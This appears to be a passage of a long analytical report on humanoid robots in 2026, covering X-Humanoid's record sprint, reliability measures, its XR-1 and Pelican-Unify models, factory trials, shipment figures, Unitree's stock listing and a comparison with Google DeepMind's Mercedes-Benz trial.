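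Much of the delay came from the remaining 2 per cent and from things motorways lack, such as pedestrians and junctions. Humanoids face a similar problem once they leave the track. Their developers may solve it faster, because they start with far better AI and computing power than car researchers had in the 1990s. Robots in a warehouse can also be kept behind barriers while they improve, which isn't possible for cars on public roads. A home robot can't work behind barriers or be allowed many mistakes, so Milford's estimate of many years is more convincing for homes.

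### A machine for one event

Walter told Live Science that the records came mostly from "mechanical optimization to perform a single task extremely well". He cited an engineering motto, "The Best Part is No Part", meaning that leaving out a part saves weight and removes something that could break. He called the stripped-down sprinters "barely humanoid". He said that they could not slow down by running into the bend, and that the winners were in no condition to stand on the podium afterwards.

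Ding had noticed the same kind of design in April in the fastest half-marathon robots, which had huge hip and knee motors, light shins and feet, and arms just large enough to help with balance. Lighter shins and feet reduce the energy a runner loses each time a foot hits the ground.

The label "single task" fits the individual machines in the 100-metre final but not the Tiangong Ultra model as a whole. Other Tiangong Ultras won the 400 and 1,500 metres and both jumps, and the longer races included bends. X-Humanoid tuned the software for each distance and may have changed the hardware between events, so these wins do not show that any one robot could do all of these events.

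Walter suggested that robots might attempt the human decathlon record next year. He considers the decathlon the true test because it demands speed, endurance, power, coordination and dexterity. But the human scoring system would let a specialised runner avoid much of that test.

Decathletes earn points in each of ten events, and the highest total wins. A robot that runs far faster than any human could therefore do badly in the throws and the pole vault and still get a high total. A better test of versatility would require the same robot to compete in all ten events and reach a minimum mark in each.

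Walter also said the Games showed that locomotion is "mostly solved", though with the help of optimisations. If he is right, the record is useful even to people who don't need a fast robot, because it suggests that engineers should now put more effort into hands, perception and recovery from mistakes. He considers a dexterous and robust hand the biggest missing piece.

His claim holds best for flat, familiar ground. The winning robot in the 400-metre obstacle race averaged only 1.6 metres per second, and several robots failed to finish the 1,500 metres. Locomotion also includes getting around a cluttered room without falling, which the 100 metres did not test.

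### Does sprint training carry over?

Guo told Baptista that learning to run gives a robot general mobility and helps it cope with different terrain. The Xinhua commentary accepts that a factory robot does not need to win a sprint, but argues that every gain in speed, stability and precision can bring robots closer to being useful.

The argument is most plausible for hardware. After the half marathon, the Honor engineer Du Xiaodi said that Lightning's liquid cooling and structural reliability could have industrial uses, according to PBS (2026). A robot that lifts boxes all day also has to get rid of heat and survive repeated loads. But Du was describing a possibility, and factory work requires different qualities from the 100 metres. A battery that can deliver a huge current for nine seconds is of little use to a robot that has to work for hours.

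Engineers can also reuse the simulator and much of the code to train a robot for stairs or rough ground, with different rewards and practice courses. The company's work on running would therefore be useful elsewhere even if the finished sprint policy were not.

There is less reason to expect the learned skill itself to transfer. The policy that failed on the competition track on the morning of the final had worked in trials, and a building site differs from a test track far more than another track does. But the policies that Tiangong Ultra raced with kept working after the change of track, so one failure doesn't prove that the skill can't transfer.

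To test whether sprinting skill transfers, engineers could train two policies for the same robot with the same total amount of practice, starting one from a sprint policy and the other from scratch. They would then send the robot over stairs, gravel and slopes that were absent from both policies' training, push it and give it loads to carry. If the robot fell less often with the policy that started from sprinting, the skill would have transferred.

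If the robot fell in 10 per cent of attempts with one policy and 5 per cent with the other, the test would need about 430 attempts with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A separate hardware test could compare how long the joints last in working robots before and after the sprint upgrades.

X-Humanoid has published no such comparison. Omni climbed the stairs at the company's headquarters, which is encouraging, but nobody can tell whether running helped without a similar robot that had never trained to run. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, spoke favourably about practical uses in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robotics advances open new opportunities for practical applications* (2026), but that interview appeared three days before the opening heat, so he could not have been judging the sprint.

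Xinhua's short video *Humanoid robot navigates complex terrain on the fly*, from November 2026, shows another company's robot, AgiBot's A3 Ultra, climbing stairs, squeezing sideways through narrow gaps and getting over obstacles. According to Xinhua, the robot navigates autonomously and adjusts its movements in real time. This is closer to Fern's test than anything in the 100 metres, though the video gives no success rate, does not establish whether the robot had seen the course before and does not connect these skills with sprinting. If robots can learn these skills directly, a company that wants robots with such skills has little reason to start with the 100 metres.

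## X-Humanoid's plan to turn speed into reliable work

A week after the 100-metre final, Guo told Baptista that his team now wanted to turn high performance into "high reliability and high usability". The team had spare robots and repair crews to help it produce the one very good run it needed to win the sprint, but a factory needs the same machine to complete ordinary tasks thousands of times.

Guo compared today's humanoids to the earliest cars, which engineers first had to make controllable. His immediate task is to make the robot's body and movement control stable enough for everyday use. He expects the AI for more complex autonomous tasks to take longer.

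This order makes practical sense. If a robot drops a box, engineers need to know whether its program or a worn joint was at fault, and they can't easily tell on a machine that keeps breaking. But X-Humanoid is also starting with what it already does best. At the Games, its robots had much more trouble with objects than with movement.

### How to measure reliability

Engineers use several measures of reliability, and a robot can do well on one and badly on another:

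- **Mean time between failures** is the total working time divided by the number of breakdowns. If ten robots work 100 hours each and have five breakdowns between them, the figure is 200 hours.
- **Availability** is the share of the time a robot is ready to work. With 200 hours between breakdowns and 8 hours for each repair, it is 200 ÷ 208, or about 96 per cent.
- **Success rate** is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task correctly.
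- **Intervention rate** is how often a person has to help, for example per hour or per 1,000 tasks.

Small failure rates add up over a long task, such as a household chore. A robot that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task only about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). To complete the task 99 per cent of the time, it can fail at only about one step in 2,000.

They also add up when a robot repeats a short task all day. In June 2026 the Chinese government announced a programme to train humanoids at real workplaces. The companies that will use the robots help set the targets and judge the results on success rate, efficiency, safety and cost, according to 新京报. An official planning template for the programme gives the example of a robot that plugs high-voltage test connectors into battery packs. The robot must position the plug to within half a millimetre, take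 no more than 15 seconds and succeed at least 99 per cent of the time.

A robot that takes 15 seconds per attempt makes 1,920 attempts in an eight-hour shift. In the table, each failure is assumed to take a person two minutes to sort out.

| Success rate | Failures per shift | Average time between failures | Robots one person could look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 58 | 8 minutes | 4 |
| 99% | 19 | 25 minutes | 12 |
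| 99.9% | 2 | 4 hours | 125 |

The last column is an upper limit, because two robots will sometimes fail at once. The 97 per cent row matches the success rate that the sewing-technology company Aitu reports for robots separating pieces of a single type of fabric, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). A robot with that success rate could be useful but would need a lot of supervision at this pace.

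The template also sets a minimum of 98 per cent accuracy in recognising connectors and cables. If every recognition error led to a failed attempt, a robot that just met this standard would miss the 99 per cent target. To reach the target, it would have to catch at least half of its recognition errors, for example by looking again before it pushes the plug in.

Proving that a robot is reliable takes many attempts. Xinhua reports a maker's claim that its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in eight hours at an electronics factory. If a robot has no failures in *n* attempts, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, or one in 760 in this case. That is a strong result for one workstation on one day, but it doesn't show how the robot would perform after months of wear.

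X-Humanoid's final production test lasts two hours, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots*. Workers also test each part for one to three hours before the robot is complete. These tests should catch faulty assembly, but a robot that breaks down at random every 20 hours on average would pass a two-hour test about 90 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its robots average at least 1,000 hours between failures, the company would need about 3,000 robot-hours without a breakdown, such as 30 robots running for 100 hours each.

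### Tang's timetable

Tang Jian, the chief technology officer, told 新京报 that load, stability, reliability and efficiency are "linear" bottlenecks, on which the industry is making steady progress, while generalisation is a "non-linear" one. He said nobody knows when a breakthrough in generalisation will come, but robots will spread very quickly once it does.

Until then he expects companies to introduce robots in three stages:

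1. **Structured and semi-structured sites**, mainly in industry. In a structured site, the same objects arrive in the same place and order. In a semi-structured one, some of this varies. Tang expects large-scale use in 2026 and 2027.
2. **Commercial services**, such as guiding shoppers or making coffee. He gave no date, but said this needed more development.
3. **Homes**, which he put at least three years away and possibly more than five. That means 2029 at the earliest.

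Tang was also certain that generalisation would improve significantly within three years. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that nobody can predict when the breakthrough will come, unless he meant progress short of a breakthrough. He said a "ChatGPT moment" in robotics would require a robot to enter an unfamiliar place and carry out any task it was given with a fairly high success rate. Even an algorithmic breakthrough would not guarantee that, he said, because physical work is so different from digital work.

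His division is useful, but reliability and generalisation overlap more than it suggests. A factory robot often fails because something has changed slightly, such as the light or the position of a part. Engineers can raise its success rate by removing this variation, with fixed lamps and trays that hold every part in place. But the more they do this, the easier the job becomes for a conventional robot arm.

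Humanoids' best early opportunities are therefore at semi-structured sites, and factories seem to be trying them there. 新京报 found in October that Chinese manufacturers were using humanoids where the position of incoming parts varied, product models changed or a job needed two arms. Each of these uses requires at least a little generalisation, so Tang's first stage also depends partly on solving that problem, and he cannot say when that will happen.

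### A planning layer and a movement layer

X-Humanoid's software has two layers, which Chinese engineers call the "big brain" and the "small brain". The upper layer works out what to do, and the lower one moves the joints and keeps the robot balanced. Tang said the upper layer, unlike the lower one, can work with many kinds of robot.

The upper layer draws on three types of AI model:

- A **vision-language model** takes in images and text and produces text. Given a picture of a dirty table and the instruction to clear it, the model might list the steps: pick up the cup, put it in the sink, wipe the table.
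- A **vision-language-action model** takes in the same kinds of information and produces robot movements. It could turn "pick up the cup" into a series of arm positions and a command to close the gripper.
- A **world model** predicts what will happen next. It might generate a short video of the cup tipping over if the robot grips it too near the rim.

Tang thinks the first type is good at planning, and the second is good at simple actions but lacks the "imagination" for complex tasks. He said world models can supply that imagination but are poor at planning long tasks. X-Humanoid has therefore merged all three into one model, Pelican-Unify, which it presented in August 2026. It had already released a vision-language model, described in *Pelican-VL 1.0* (2025).

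In Pelican-Unify, text, images, video and actions share one internal format. Ju Xiaozhu, who leads the company's work on large models, told 北京日报 that the model reasons and plans in this format, then generates a video of the expected result and the actions. In principle, this lets training improve all of these abilities together. With separate models, a planner may specify a movement that the action model cannot produce.

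X-Humanoid's researchers write in *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026) that the merged model keeps the abilities of specialised models and works better as a whole, but that they "do not claim general embodied intelligence". Embodied intelligence is AI that acts through a physical body.

The company offers its models to other developers through a platform called HuiSi KaiWu (慧思开物). According to Tang, the platform includes ready-made skills such as walking, grasping and opening doors, which developers can combine by dragging blocks on a screen. A factory could use it to set up a new job without training a model from scratch, if the skills the job needs already work well enough.

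### How XR-1 learns from different robots

X-Humanoid has published far more about the performance of XR-1, its open-source vision-language-action model, than about its robots' work in factories. In *XR-1*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain how they trained the model and report more than 14,000 real-world attempts at over 120 tasks. Most of the team works at X-Humanoid, and Tang is the corresponding author.

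The team wanted to learn from recordings of many different robots and from videos of people. But a command for one robot's elbow may be meaningless for another robot, and a video of a person contains no joint commands. The researchers therefore used a shared list of codes for short movements across all the recordings.

Training has three stages. In the first, one neural network compares two video frames taken a short time apart and compresses the change between them into a code. To check that the code captures the change, another part of the network tries to rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and the code. A parallel network does the same with the robot's joint readings and commands. Both choose from the same list of codes, and training reduces the sum of three errors:

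total error = picture error + movement error + mismatch

The mismatch is large when the two networks' outputs for the same moment differ. If the camera shakes, for example, the picture changes but the joints do not, so the mismatch discourages the picture network from recording the shake. Without the mismatch term, the average success rate on six test tasks fell from 66.7 to 48.3 per cent. For videos of people, the researchers used only the picture error.

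In the second stage, the full model learns to predict the codes from an instruction and the current camera images, and to produce robot actions. In the third, the researchers fine-tune the model on demonstrations of particular tasks, performed by the robot that will do them.

Fan and colleagues tested the model on six robot bodies, including two Tiangong humanoids and several robot arms. Tang told 新京报 that the version released in early 2026 works with seven robot bodies, so the company may have added one after the experiments.

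### XR-1's results

The most relevant test used Tiangong 2.0, a humanoid not used in the first two stages of training. After fine-tuning, XR-1 succeeded in 72.0 per cent of attempts across 20 tasks, compared with 41.0 per cent for the best rival, π0.5 from the American company Physical Intelligence.

XR-1's results varied widely between tasks. Its best result was 90 per cent, which it reached on six tasks, including stacking brake parts and placing a circuit board. It reached only 15 per cent on assembling a valve and on collecting screws. Factories require a lot of high-precision work, which the researchers acknowledge remains difficult.

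The robot made 20 attempts at each task, which is enough to compare models but not to establish factory-level reliability. If a robot succeeds 18 times out of 20, its true success rate could be from about 68 to 99 per cent. X-Humanoid's team also trained the rival models itself, and π0.5 scored zero on five of the 20 tasks. π0.5's own developers might have achieved better results with it, although poor tuning is unlikely to explain all of a 31-point gap.

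To test generalisation, the researchers changed the conditions of two tasks on a pair of Franka robot arms. They compared XR-1 with π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence.

| Task | Change from training | XR-1 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping up rubbish | New kinds of rubbish | 65% | 15% |
| Sweeping up rubbish | New dustpan | 60% | 50% |
| Sweeping up rubbish | Moving distractions | 55% | 5% |
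| Hanging up a cup | Different background | 55% | 30% |
| Hanging up a cup | Different lighting | 30% | 15% |
| Hanging up a cup | Stationary distractions | 30% | 10% |

XR-1 did better than π0 every time, but its success rate averaged only 49 per cent. After a change of lighting, it hung up a cup in three out of ten attempts, far below the 99 per cent in the government's template. These results date from November 2025, and X-Humanoid's newer models probably do better.

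In another of the paper's tests, the researchers gave XR-1 just 20 demonstrations of each of 15 new tasks on Tiangong 2.0. A single XR-1 model learned all 15 and outperformed two older methods that used a separate model for each task. If this also works in factories, an operator could teach a robot a new task in a morning or so, though making the robot reliable at it would take longer.

### Millions of hours of data

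Tang thinks that generalisation will require at least a million hours of training data, and perhaps more than ten million. XR-1's experiments support the idea that more data helps. With 1 per cent of the data in the first stage, the average success rate on six tasks was 29.2 per cent. It rose to 38.3 per cent with a tenth of the data, 53.3 per cent with half and 65.0 per cent with all of it. Adding a large set of the team's own robot recordings in the second stage raised it to about 82 per cent.

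The gains showed no sign of levelling off, but the results came from one robot and six tasks, and they cannot show whether a million hours would be enough. The full dataset contains about 164 million video frames, or roughly 1,500 to 4,600 hours at 10 to 30 frames per second. Tang's lower figure is at least 200 times as much.

Collecting this data with robots alone would be expensive. At X-Humanoid's data centre, a worker stands beside each robot and controls it through a task while the system records its joint angles and forces, 新京报 reported in June. If each worker recorded 2,000 usable hours a year, collecting a million hours in a year would take 500 workers and 500 robots, and collecting ten million would take 5,000 of each. The company also collects data without robots by recording people who wear a headband with a camera.

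Tang considers variety in recordings more important than quantity, and says it is in very short supply because recordings made in data centres are too alike. X-Humanoid's centre has more than 30 mock settings, including kitchens, bedrooms, shops and fast-food restaurants, and staff can rearrange them. But a mock kitchen is tidier and more predictable than real ones. Tang also wants robots to learn at real workplaces, like apprentices, and the government's training programme is meant to make that possible.

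The company's quality checks may also remove useful recordings. Mu Chao, a product manager at the centre, said a recording passes only if the robot completes the main task without a collision and the images are good enough. This keeps bad examples out of the training data, but if staff discard every failed attempt, they will leave few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

### The factory trial

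X-Humanoid's best-known industrial trial is at Foton Cummins, an engine maker in Beijing. Baptista reports that the wheeled Tianyi 2.0 has lifted boxes weighing 8 to 12 kilograms onto shelves there. The factory calls this an early-stage exploration.

In a press release for the CES technology show in January 2026, X-Humanoid made the deployment sound more advanced. The company said that Tianyi 2.0 and the humanoid Tiangong 2.0 were "now operating" on an unmanned production line at the plant, and that they picked up, carried and placed bins autonomously and adapted to different shelf heights and container types.

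Both accounts could be true if the robots worked on a real production line as part of a trial. But the factory's description is better evidence of how far the work has progressed, because it comes from the customer and Baptista reported it eight months later. Neither account includes the number of boxes moved per hour, the success rate or how often workers had to step in. A month of these figures would show more about the robot's value than its maximum load does.

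The weight is respectable next to the 16 kilograms that won the heavy class at the Games, especially since a factory robot has to lift boxes repeatedly without overheating or dropping one. Tianyi's wheels make this easier, but they also make the trial weak evidence for Guo's view that running develops useful mobility.

Speed matters as well. Tang said that robots in the scenario contests were gradually approaching human efficiency. But UBTech, which invests in X-Humanoid, said in January that its own factory humanoid, the Walker S2, was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a short profile by MERICS, a German research institute on China. A robot at half speed could still match one worker's daily output by working two shifts, but only if it rarely needed help.

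### Seventeen floors, and a document delivery

Omni's stair climb is better evidence that running robots can become useful in other ways. Baptista reports that in an internal test in 2026, the robot climbed from the first floor of X-Humanoid's headquarters to the 17th. If each of the 16 storeys has about 20 steps, it climbed about 320 steps. A robot that fell on 1 per cent of steps would reach the top only about 4 per cent of the time, so Omni's fall rate was probably below 1 per cent, unless it needed many attempts.

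The company has not said how many attempts it made, whether anyone helped or how long the climb took. Stairs in an office building are also very regular. A delivery robot would have to cope with people coming the other way and with loads that block its view of its feet.

Guo expects smaller humanoids such as Omni to be used early on in commercial services and light industry. When X-Humanoid launched Omni in August, it listed more modest uses: software development, data collection, teaching, guiding visitors and performing. These are sensible first markets, because a fall in a university laboratory does much less damage than one that stops a production line. But sales in these markets would not show that the robot can do a factory worker's job.

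Guo suggested using Ultra for outdoor inspection and emergency rescue. Such work requires a connection in places without a mobile network. Xinhua's *Beijing's 'Embodied Tien Kung' Humanoid Robot Connects to Satellite in Pioneering Trial* (2026) describes a Tiangong robot that took a document from a driverless vehicle and delivered it to an industrial park while sending live video through a satellite. This could let a distant operator monitor a robot at a disaster site, but the demonstration didn't test the robot's ability to cross rubble.

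### Tiangong 3.0 and the missing sales figures

X-Humanoid's main product for practical work is Tiangong 3.0, which it released on 10 February 2026. Beijing Daily's *Beijing's Humanoid Robots See Another Upgrade* (2026) says the robot can keep its balance on rough ground, kneel, bend and work in tight spaces. It also has standard connections for extra equipment, so customers can adapt it to different jobs. The article describes tests in simulated industrial settings but gives no success rates.

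In June, X-Humanoid said it would begin delivering Tiangong 3.0 in volume in the second half of 2026. 北京日报's *“天工3.0”下半年开启规模化量产* (2026) reports that the robot will use the S600, a chip from the Chinese company D-Robotics. The two companies shrank their AI models to less than a fifth of their original size to run them on the chip. A robot that runs its models on board can keep working when its network connection fails, although smaller models are often less capable.

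X-Humanoid expects mass production to cut the robot's overall cost by more than half, according to 钛媒体's *北京人形全尺寸通用人形机器人天工3.0将于2026年下半年量产交付*. No public report seems to confirm that volume deliveries have begun.

The company does not disclose how many of its robots it has sold or put into commercial use. Baptista describes its customers as universities, research institutes and companies that are exploring industrial uses. The closest thing to a sales figure comes from 北京青年报, which reported in June that X-Humanoid's pilot production line had delivered more than 1,000 humanoids.

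That number could easily mislead. The line also makes small batches for universities, research institutes and start-ups, so some of the robots may not be X-Humanoid's own designs. Others may have gone to the company's data centre or its many competition teams. Even if X-Humanoid sold most of them, the number doesn't distinguish robots in university laboratories from those that move boxes every day.

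## What the record shows about China's lead in humanoid robots

Baptista called the 8.64-second run "a rare window into China's growing lead in humanoid robotics". But a lead could mean having the best hardware for movement, making the most robots at the lowest cost, having the best AI for handling objects, or getting the most useful work out of the robots.

China makes by far the most humanoid robots and probably has a large lead in hardware for running. Nobody has fairly compared its AI for manipulation with that of other countries. China has also put the most humanoids into workplaces, but the companies have published too little to show how much work those robots do.

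### Who did not race

Only 25 of the 666 teams at the Games came from outside China. The reported results include no robot from Tesla, Figure AI, Boston Dynamics or Agility Robotics, the best-known American makers, so these firms almost certainly did not enter. The race therefore provides no basis for ranking China against the United States.

It doesn't show that the American firms would have lost, either, because they have had little reason to build a sprinter. Agility, for example, designed its robot Digit for warehouses. The best-known American time over 100 metres is still the one a university team set with Cassie in 2022. Nobody knows what a large American company could do with a year of work and a comparable budget. If Fern is right that the recent gains came from engineering and investment, a well-funded rival could probably catch up, provided it could get the parts.

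### Four fast robots in seven months

Between February and August 2026, four Chinese companies (MirrorMe, Unitree, Honor and X-Humanoid) reported humanoids that could run at about 10 metres per second or more. No foreign firm seems to have reported a comparable speed. The four reports suggest an advantage that many Chinese firms share. They are better evidence of a national lead than Tiangong Ultra's win alone, which could be the work of one exceptional team.

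Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, told Xinhua shortly before the Games that the mechanical side of humanoid robotics was advancing rapidly, "most especially in China".

China's advantage is in mechanical parts more than in computing. According to *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026), Unitree's H2 humanoid is to use Jetson Thor, a chip from the American company Nvidia. American research also uses Chinese hardware. When Google DeepMind tested an earlier robot model in July, it fitted some of its robots with hands from Inspire Robots, a Beijing company.

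### Why Chinese firms can redesign so quickly

Electric cars and humanoids need many of the same parts, including motors, batteries, power electronics and sensors. *Humanoid robots in China* (Ni, 2026) explains that Chinese robot makers can therefore use suppliers that already serve carmakers, which makes building at scale cheaper. Jack Hallewell, co-founder of the industry website Humanoid Robotics Technology, told Ni that close links between suppliers, research institutes and robot firms also let Chinese teams build and test prototypes much faster than teams in the US or Europe usually do.

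Faster delivery of parts lets a team try more redesigns. About 18 weeks passed between the April half marathon and the opening of the Games. If each redesign needs two weeks of testing, a team can complete two in that time when new parts take six weeks to arrive, or six when they take one week. These delivery times are illustrative, but Honor did lengthen Lightning's legs between the two events.

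Shared suppliers cannot fully explain China's lead, because some firms make key parts themselves. Unitree has developed its own motors, gearboxes, controllers and laser scanners, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). X-Humanoid designs its own joints. Both presumably still buy magnets, bearings and machined metal from other companies.

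State-backed centres make it cheaper for others to start working on humanoid robots. X-Humanoid, which has both state and private owners, publishes training code and AI models and makes small batches of robots for universities and start-ups. A student team can start with a working robot instead of taking a year to build one.

Government support extends well beyond the centres. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 includes AI that acts through physical bodies among its priority industries, and calls for more funding and ways to share the risk. Campbell reports that the American congressman John Moolenaar accused Unitree of benefiting from "generous state subsidies" that could bankrupt American competitors.

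China has more than 140 humanoid makers, and public contests give them a shared deadline and a published result. After Lightning's half marathon in April, every sprint team knew it had to be much faster by August. Organisers can also use the rules to direct engineering work, as they did in 2026 by requiring autonomy on the track and halving the scores of remote-controlled robots in the practical contests. But teams optimise for whatever the contest measures, and the 100 metres did not reward stopping safely or lasting 1,000 hours.

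Baptista credits state-backed research, deep supply chains and intense competition with speeding up progress. All three are plausible causes, but their effects are hard to separate because most Chinese firms benefit from all of them.

### How many robots China makes

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. For the same period, Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), and IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026).

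| Research firm | World total | Chinese makers' share | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | at least 86% | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 97% | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 95% | over 8,600 | about 5,000 |

Counterpoint's 86 per cent is a minimum because it covers only the five largest makers, all of them Chinese.

Chinese industry groups give higher totals. One alliance counted more than 30,000 robots from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Baptista, Park and Chen, in *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says*, cite an industry body's count of over 40,000. The totals probably differ because the counts include different kinds of robots, such as small or wheeled ones. Even for Unitree alone, Counterpoint's figure is about 40 per cent higher than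 IDC's. These differences are far too small to put China's first place in doubt.

According to IDC, Chinese firms made 95 per cent of the robots, and customers in China bought 77.9 per cent. But TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) presents the second figure as the share that China shipped.

China's lead extends beyond its home market. Customers outside China bought about 22 per cent of the world's humanoids, but foreign makers produced only 5 per cent. Even if foreign makers sold nothing in China, Chinese firms must have supplied the other 17 percentage points, or about three-quarters of the robots bought abroad.

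That share may fall, because in July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission banned future imports of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots, citing national security. The ban exempts models already on sale, according to *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%* (Gordon, 2026). Unitree earned 18 per cent of its 2025 revenue in the US. Market shares will now reflect trade barriers as well as the robots' quality and price.

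Shipments kept growing after the Games. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 in all of 2025, with Tesla and Figure far behind the Chinese leaders, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026). These counts may understate American output, because a company that keeps its robots for its own factories might not report them as shipments.

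AgiBot led the third quarter with 28.8 per cent, followed by Unitree with 26.1 and UBTech with 19.8, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Booster Robotics and Galbot, also Chinese, completed the top five.

X-Humanoid, the maker of the fastest robot, is a fairly small seller. It was not in Counterpoint's top five in either period. Leju Robotics came fifth in the first half with 650 robots, so by Counterpoint's count X-Humanoid shipped fewer than that.

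### What the robots cost

According to IDC, the average price of a humanoid robot fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. Chinese firms made nearly all of the robots, so the average is effectively a Chinese price and a poor guide to what American robots cost.

Prices vary widely. Unitree announced its small R1 at 39,900 yuan, or about $5,900, according to Bloomberg's August 2025 article *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says*. Ni writes that a humanoid with add-ons and advanced features can still cost 500,000 yuan, or about $71,000.

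Xi Yue, co-founder of the Beijing company Robot Era, told Ni that many manufacturers will buy a robot if it pays for itself within two to three years. For a job that pays 100,000 yuan a year, that means a price of 200,000 to 300,000 yuan. The average humanoid already costs about 200,000 yuan, but that average includes many small robots that could not do a factory job.

A 500,000-yuan robot that fully replaced one such worker would take five years to pay for itself, before maintenance costs. At half the worker's speed, it would take ten years, or five if it worked two shifts. China's cost advantage therefore helps factories only if the robots are fast and reliable enough.

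### Unitree's stock market debut

Unitree listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026, three days before the Games opened. It sold shares at 150.80 yuan each. They opened at 1,100 yuan and closed at 845, 460 per cent above the offer price, according to eWeek's *Unitree Robotics Soars More Than 600% in Shanghai Debut* (2026).

Gordon puts Unitree's value after its first day of trading at about $66 billion, but that figure matches the opening price. At the closing price, the company's roughly 404.5 million shares, a count given in Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026), were worth about 342 billion yuan, or $50 billion. That was still more than the $39 billion at which private investors had valued Figure, the most valuable American robotics company, in September 2025.

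The jump in Unitree's share price is weak evidence about robots. Chinese regulators tend to keep offer prices low to protect small investors, so popular shares often soar on their first day. The memory-chip maker CXMT also rose 460 per cent on its debut in July. Semafor's *Robotics giant Unitree’s shares surge in Shanghai debut* (2026) describes Unitree's rise as part of a wider Chinese rush into technology shares.

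The closing price also makes sense only if earnings grow enormously. The offer price was 219 times earnings, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges nearly 630% on Shanghai market debut* (2026), so the closing price was more than 1,200 times earnings. The shares fell about 19 per cent the next day.

Unitree raised about $900 million at the offer price, and it plans to spend the money on AI models, hardware, new products and manufacturing. The gains from the first-day rise went to the investors who had bought at that price, not to Unitree.

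Unitree's accounts are better evidence of its strength than its share price. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue rose 56 per cent to 1.82 billion yuan and its profit reached 387 million yuan, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Most of its customers, however, are universities and research institutes. Unitree's stock market listing was unrelated to X-Humanoid's sprint, which came later.

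### Does the "brain" lag?

Chinese founders have been some of the bluntest critics of robot AI. "The hardware is largely there," said Wang Qian, who runs the Shenzhen start-up X Square Robot, in Reuters' *Chinese Robot Startup Tackles Complexities of Household Chores* (2026). "But the brain hasn't caught up." He said a robot running a marathon mainly has to deal with constant gravity, whereas a hand error of 0.1 millimetres can ruin a task.

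His company's cleaning robots had worked in more than 50 homes by April, always alongside a human cleaner. The robots sometimes put slippers in the kitchen or stopped halfway through wiping a table. When one got stuck, an employee took over remotely.

In August 2025, Wang Xingxing of Unitree thought the industry was one to three years from a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT. A year later, he estimated two to ten years. He also said that Unitree's robots were less efficient than human workers and needed retraining for every new task, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from ‘ChatGPT moment’* (2026). Wang He, the founder of Galbot, is more optimistic and expects the breakthrough by 2028.

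These founders are comparing the robots' AI with their bodies. American robots have the same weakness, so the comparison does not show that Chinese AI is behind American AI. Walsh's question of whether the "brains" will advance as fast as the mechanics applies to both countries.

In January 2026, Ni argued that China trailed the US in robot software and that restricted access to advanced AI chips and simulation software from companies such as Nvidia was slowing it down. But in August, Xi Yue, who sells Chinese robots, told Xinhua that China had "a leading edge in embodied AI algorithms". He gave no test results to support this.

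The chip restrictions matter much less for running than for handling objects. A university laboratory could afford the few graphics cards that Huang and colleagues used to train their sprinter. Models that combine vision, language and action are much larger and need far more computing. Their developers also lack varied recordings of robots at work. China's large output of humanoids could help, because many of them go to centres that collect training data.

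Chinese firms seem to have options for the computer inside the robot. Unitree has the Nvidia chip for its H2, and X-Humanoid chose a Chinese one for Tiangong 3.0. But the H2 deal concerns a robot for research institutions and does not show that Chinese firms can buy all the chips they want for training.

The best evidence against a large software gap is that X-Humanoid's XR-1 beat the American model π0.5 in a comparison X-Humanoid ran itself. The result shows that a Chinese laboratory could build a competitive model despite the restrictions, but a developer's own test is not enough to show that China is ahead.

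### Google's robot at Mercedes-Benz

The strongest recent American result came in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. The model worked with a second one, which kept track of the overall job, to control Apollo 2, a humanoid from the Texas company Apptronik, on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany.

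The robot picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time without human control, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). This was a proof of concept, and Google did not say how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or whether it kept up with the line.

How good a 96 per cent success rate is also depends on what counts as one success. If each bracket counts separately and the robot picks one every 15 seconds, it will fail about 77 times in an eight-hour shift. If a success means filling a container with ten brackets, the robot must get each bracket right about 99.6 per cent of the time, which is much more impressive.

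The success rates reported by AgiBot and Google can't be used to rank the countries, because the two robots did different jobs and a company can raise its rate by choosing an easier one. AgiBot claims eight hours of factory work without an error, which is nominally better than Google's 96 per cent.

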